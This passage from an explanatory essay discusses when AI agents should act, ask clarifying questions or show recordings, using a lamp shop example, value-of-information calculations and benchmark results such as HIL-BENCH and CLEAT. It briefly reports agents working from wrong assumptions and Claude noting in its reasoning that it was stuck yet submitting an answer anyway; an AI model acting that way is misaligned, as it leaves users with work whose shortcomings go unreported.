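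The owner must be able to tell which fault a label names. If a recording shows a picture loading late and the lettering changing at the same time, the owner could think "layout shift" means either one. The agent should instead show the same page with and without a single fault, much as Chrome's announcement did for scroll anchoring. Revealing the technical term only after the owner has chosen may also help, because someone who half knows "layout shift" might choose a recording for its familiar label, even if it shows the wrong fault.

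People would probably learn from such labels, since some people in the spreadsheet study said they had picked up wording from the restatements. But neither that study nor the APPO study tested whether people could use a term correctly a month later, which would be stronger evidence than their own reports.

The agent can also record, as the Bell group proposed, that this owner used "jumping" to describe a lost scroll position. But the owner may call the same problem "skipping" next time.

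## When should an agent act, ask or show?

An agent that receives "stop the page jumping" can fix the most likely fault immediately, ask the owner a question, or show recordings of possible faults. Fixing the wrong fault wastes work, while questions and recordings take up the owner's time. The agent can use decision theory to compare all three options on one scale.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. For a question, it is the best outcome the agent can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now, minus the cost of asking:

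V = Eₒ[max_y E(U(y) | o)] − max_y E(U(y)) − c

Here y is something the agent could do, U(y) is how much the user would value the result, o is an answer and c is the cost. The agent doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. Pranav M R and colleagues start from the same formula without c and limit the number of questions instead.

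Suppose the lamp shop's four possible causes are equally likely, the right repair is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. The agent makes one repair, either immediately or based on an answer it first gets from the owner.

| What the agent does first | Chance of the right repair | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and repairs one fault at once | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Asks a technical question | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
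| Asks a plain-language question | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Shows four short recordings | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Shows four recordings that include the real fault half the time | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The value of information is the net value minus the 0.25 from acting at once, so it is 0.10 for the technical question, 0.50 for the plain one and 0.55 for the recordings. In the last row, the real fault may be one the agent hasn't thought of, so acting at once would also be worth less than 0.25.

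These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on whether the owner can answer. Both questions carry the same penalty, but the plain one scores 0.40 higher because the owner answers it correctly twice as often. The recordings score only 0.05 higher than the plain question. That advantage disappears if the real fault is missing from the recordings more than about 6% of the time, since 0.94 × 0.90 − 0.10 ≈ 0.75.

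Adding a "none of these" option to the recordings would recover most of the loss. Suppose the real fault is missing from the recordings half the time, the owner always notices, and the agent then asks the plain question. The net value is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.725, compared with 0.35 when the owner has to pick one of the four recordings.

Asking a question can also be worse than not asking. Under the earlier assumption, images cause the jumping in 50% of shops, banners in 20%, fonts in 15% and scrolling in 15%. Suppose the owner answers the technical question correctly 40% of the time, and otherwise gives each of the three wrong answers equally often. If the owner says "scroll restoration", the weight for scrolling is 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06, and the weight for images is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, so images are still the more likely cause. The same is true if the owner blames banners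 or fonts. The agent would therefore repair the images whatever the owner said, so asking only lowers the expected value by 0.05.

### An informative answer can be useless

The question that would teach an agent the most about a user may not help it decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive would help it choose. Asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about them but wouldn't help with the choice, because both flights are on the same airline.

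They also give a mathematical version. Suppose the user knows how a coin landed and knows a whole number from 1 to 8. The agent earns a point for calling the coin correctly. Learning the number provides three bits of information (log₂ 8), while learning how the coin landed provides only one. But only learning how the coin landed improves the agent's chance of earning the point, from 50% to 100%.

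The value of an answer also depends on the agent that receives it. If an agent ignores the answer, as Qwen 3 Coder sometimes did with file locations, asking was a waste of time. Huang and colleagues therefore define a question's value for a particular agent as

g = Q − V

where Q is the agent's expected result if it asks and then carries on, and V is its expected result if it just carries on. V includes the benefit of any questions the agent would have asked later anyway.

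An agent can find some answers without asking the user. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its predictions. For example, an agent can read the code to learn whether the lamp shop's photos have dimensions. It has to ask the owner only which movement they were complaining about.

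Suppose the agent opens the shop in a browser and finds that the photos lack dimensions and the list loses its place. It no longer needs to mention banners or fonts. It may not need to ask anything, because it could repair both faults without removing anything the owner is likely to want. Repairing without asking wouldn't work if one possible repair removed the anchor links or replaced the typeface, since the owner would lose something if the agent guessed wrong.

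### Questions, examples and people's own descriptions

The formula requires an estimate of how often people can answer, which only experiments with real users can provide. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways for people to convey what they wanted. Each of the 388 participants used one method for one subject: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

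Some people wrote a description of their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked open questions ("What hobbies or activities do you enjoy"), asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for them to judge, such as whether to accept a particular address. For the articles only, two more groups judged examples from an existing collection of news stories.

Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had written. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a 0.8 chance, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no.

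GPT-4's questions and examples led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the score also counted how quickly the information arrived. Yes-or-no questions beat descriptions for all three subjects, although the difference for the loaf of bread was not reliable. People generally found answering GPT-4 no harder than writing a description, and often easier.

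The best method depended on the subject. For articles, open questions did especially well compared with having people judge existing news stories. People can say "I like tennis" faster than they can show it by accepting and rejecting headlines. For email addresses, GPT-4's example cases were the only method that reliably beat having no information about the person.

The predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions of email addresses than with no information. The difference might have been chance, but some descriptions were also wrong. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". They could recognize an acceptable address, but the rule they wrote excluded it. A lamp shop owner could make the same mistake by telling an agent that nothing on the page should move when they still want the menu to slide open.

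Seeing examples or answering questions might have changed what people wanted. To check, Li and colleagues compared the final judgments of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a description, and found no such effect. The conversations lasted five minutes and were about opinions that most people already have, so this is weaker evidence about an owner who has never thought about blank gaps and small jumps.

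The participants also had more help with vocabulary than the owner does. The instructions for the email task explained the terms "local-part", "domain" and "subdomain", and the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid unexplained jargon. Only about 20 people used each method for that task, so the study could have missed sizeable differences. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which may ask better questions.

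### Do agents know when to ask?

A good question helps only if the agent asks it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 500 requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information. Another model graded each reply out of ten and deducted four points if its questions missed the most important gap.

The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. The four newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, far better than most older models, but its score fell after almost any addition to the request, even a limit on answer length. The test covered only single replies from chat assistants. Every request had something missing, so a model that always asked a sensible question would have done very well. The scores therefore don't measure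 whether a model can tell when a question is unnecessary.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested that judgment in agents in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 database and software tasks and removed three to five facts from each or made them vague. One database task, for example, referred to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask questions of a simulated person, played by a language model. The model supplied a missing fact only if the question was clearly about it, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking.

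The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, had to ask | Software, all facts given | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |

The drop is partly due to the test's design, because an agent had to find every gap to pass. If a task has four gaps and an agent finds each one 62% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the database tasks, it will find all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15). Ordinary tasks are seldom this strict. But no model found more than 39% of the gaps in the software tasks.

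Elfeki and colleagues wanted to penalise needless questions too, so they combined two measures. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were about a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asked about. Their score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the experiment, 62% on the database tasks. On the software tasks, no model scored above 42%.

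The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the database failures that the researchers attributed to poor alignment with the task, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

Many of the gaps could be found only during the work. Claude found 63% of them when it could look at the database, but 11% when it could only read the task description and ask questions. An agent that asks all its questions before looking at anything will therefore miss many gaps. The lamp shop's agent may not realise that fonts involve a choice until it has read the code that loads them.

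Agents can be trained to ask better questions. Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by adding 0.3 to its reward for each question about a real gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also added up to 1 for the share of gaps it found. Its questions and its success rate both improved. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

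Huang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to estimate g. From the same point in a task, they ran the agent several times with a question and several times without it. If its average score was 0.8 with the question and 0.5 without, the question was worth 0.3 at that point. A small add-on model learned to predict these differences, and the finished agent asked a question whenever the predicted value was above zero.

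On a mix of vague and complete instructions, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. It decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all the instructions, up from 65.74% before training. The researchers also compared ways of choosing practice questions. The agent passed 35% of a set of airline customer-service tasks when they chose the questions by expected benefit, 23% when they chose by how much information the questions would reveal, and 27% when they used neither guide.

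Two features of CLEAT limit what we can learn from it about users who lack the words. First, it applies no penalty for asking a question unless the test sets one, so any question with even a slight benefit counts as worth asking. Second, when information is missing, it always asks "Could you tell me:" followed by the missing item. The lamp shop owner couldn't answer "Could you tell me: the cause of the layout shift?" The simulated users could answer such questions, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method works with real people.

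In one example, a simulated user answered a question about a trip indirectly, asking for "the same airline logo on every plane". Before training, the agent copied this phrase into a flight search, which failed. After training, it correctly interpreted the phrase as a request to stay with one airline.

### Separating the asking from the work

Another approach leaves the model as it is and has a second agent look for gaps in the instructions. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster tested this on underspecified software tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair of agents solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

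*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 70.4% when it had the complete instructions. The pair of agents therefore closed nearly all of that gap. They asked questions in about 69% of tasks, averaging three each time. When Kimi K2.6 replaced Claude, it asked questions in 87% of tasks and averaged nearly nine, but the pair solved the same share of tasks as before.

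The results look much better than those of Elfeki and colleagues mainly because the tasks differed. An agent could solve more than half of them without asking anything, and it could succeed without filling every gap.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions. Its own method first gathers many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. This is close to the rule that an answer is worth having only if it could change the decision. Among four methods tested with a limit of five questions, CONTRA best balanced finding necessary questions with avoiding needless ones. This held for agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CONTRA also did better than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands when they used the same model.

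According to Elfeki and colleagues, Claude Code has a tool for asking users questions, called AskUserQuestion, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. The researchers argue that agents rarely use these features at the right time. However, they tested four models in a research system rather than in these products, and newer models have since surpassed those four, so the failure rates may not apply to the agents people use now.

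### When a wrong guess is cheap

Acting first makes the most sense when a mistake is easy to spot and undo. In the lamp shop example so far, the agent has had only one attempt. Suppose instead that it can keep trying until it finds the right repair, and let d be the loss from each failed attempt, including the owner's time to check it and the agent's time to undo it.

With four equally likely causes, an agent that starts work immediately will fail 0, 1, 2 or 3 times before it succeeds, or 1.5 times on average. If it asks the plain question first, it succeeds at once 80% of the time. Otherwise it fails twice on average, which comes to 0.4 failures overall. The two approaches are worth

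act first: 1 − 1.5d

ask first: 1 − 0.05 − 0.4d

Acting first is better if d, the penalty for a failed attempt, is below about 0.045, slightly less than the penalty for asking the question. If d is 0.01, acting first is worth 0.985 and asking first 0.946. If d is 0.20, acting first is worth 0.70 and asking first 0.87.

An agent can limit the damage from failed attempts by working on a copy of the shop, so that customers never see a bad repair. It can also make one small change at a time and tell the owner exactly what to try: "Open a lamp, go back, and see whether the list has moved." It is harder to limit how much attention the owner must give, and someone who has checked three failed repairs may not look closely at the fourth.

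Questions also interrupt people. An owner who has handed over a job to get on with something else may find a question about a detail more annoying than a small mistake. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know that a request is ambiguous and still prefer the most useful answer the model can give immediately, even if it has to make assumptions. Elfeki and colleagues note that using an agent that asks fifty questions about a task is slower than doing the work by hand.

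A first attempt can also reveal what someone wants, as a question can. In Kim and colleagues' poem example, a user who couldn't name a pet recognised one in a draft. A draft may therefore be worth making even if it is probably wrong, because the owner can learn from it. This works better for a page, which the owner can judge by looking, than for something like a rule for calculating sales tax, which may look fine and go wrong only on unusual orders.

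A question can have most of the benefits of a draft if it contains the agent's best guess, because the user then only has to confirm or correct it. In the ClarEval tests by Li and colleagues, CodeLlama was told to "organize" a list and assumed that the user wanted it sorted in ascending order. GPT-5 Coder asked, "By 'organize', do you mean sorting the list?" It also asked whether the order should be ascending or descending. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the order.

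### When a wrong guess is expensive

Some mistakes can't be undone. An agent can restore a deleted link from a backup, but it can't take back an email sent to 4,000 customers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that unwarranted assumptions can lead to poor results, safety risks from misused tools and wasted computation.

Suppose a wrong action does harm worth L and the agent gets only one try. With four equally likely readings of the instruction, acting at once is worth 0.25 − 0.75L, which is worse than doing nothing if L is more than a third. If L is 1, acting at once is worth −0.50, and asking the plain question first is worth 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.55.

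The answer to that question is still wrong one time in five. So just before taking a step that nobody can undo, the agent should check again by describing the result in terms the owner can judge. "I am about to email 4,000 customers about the new prices" is easier to refuse than "Proceed with the campaign?" The agent shouldn't ask for approval of every trivial change, because the owner would soon learn to say yes without reading.

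Asking early is also more useful in long tasks, because one wrong guess can spoil hours of later work. The owner is more likely to be at the keyboard in the first few minutes than three hours later, when a question could go unanswered overnight.

But an agent that asks too early won't yet know what to ask. It can read the code and reproduce the fault before it changes anything, then ask its questions together. According to the blog post on *Ask or Assume?*, the pair of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 42% of their questions early in the task and 43% in the middle. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it may already have built on a wrong assumption. If a new question comes up after the owner has left, the agent can continue with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

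One job can need all of these approaches. The lamp shop's agent can add dimensions to the photos without asking, because that is easy to undo and unlikely to bother anyone. It should show the owner the plainer typeface before using it, since the owner may have a preference but not know it until they see the typeface. If it can't tell whether an old customer list is still in use, it should ask the owner and leave the list alone until they answer.
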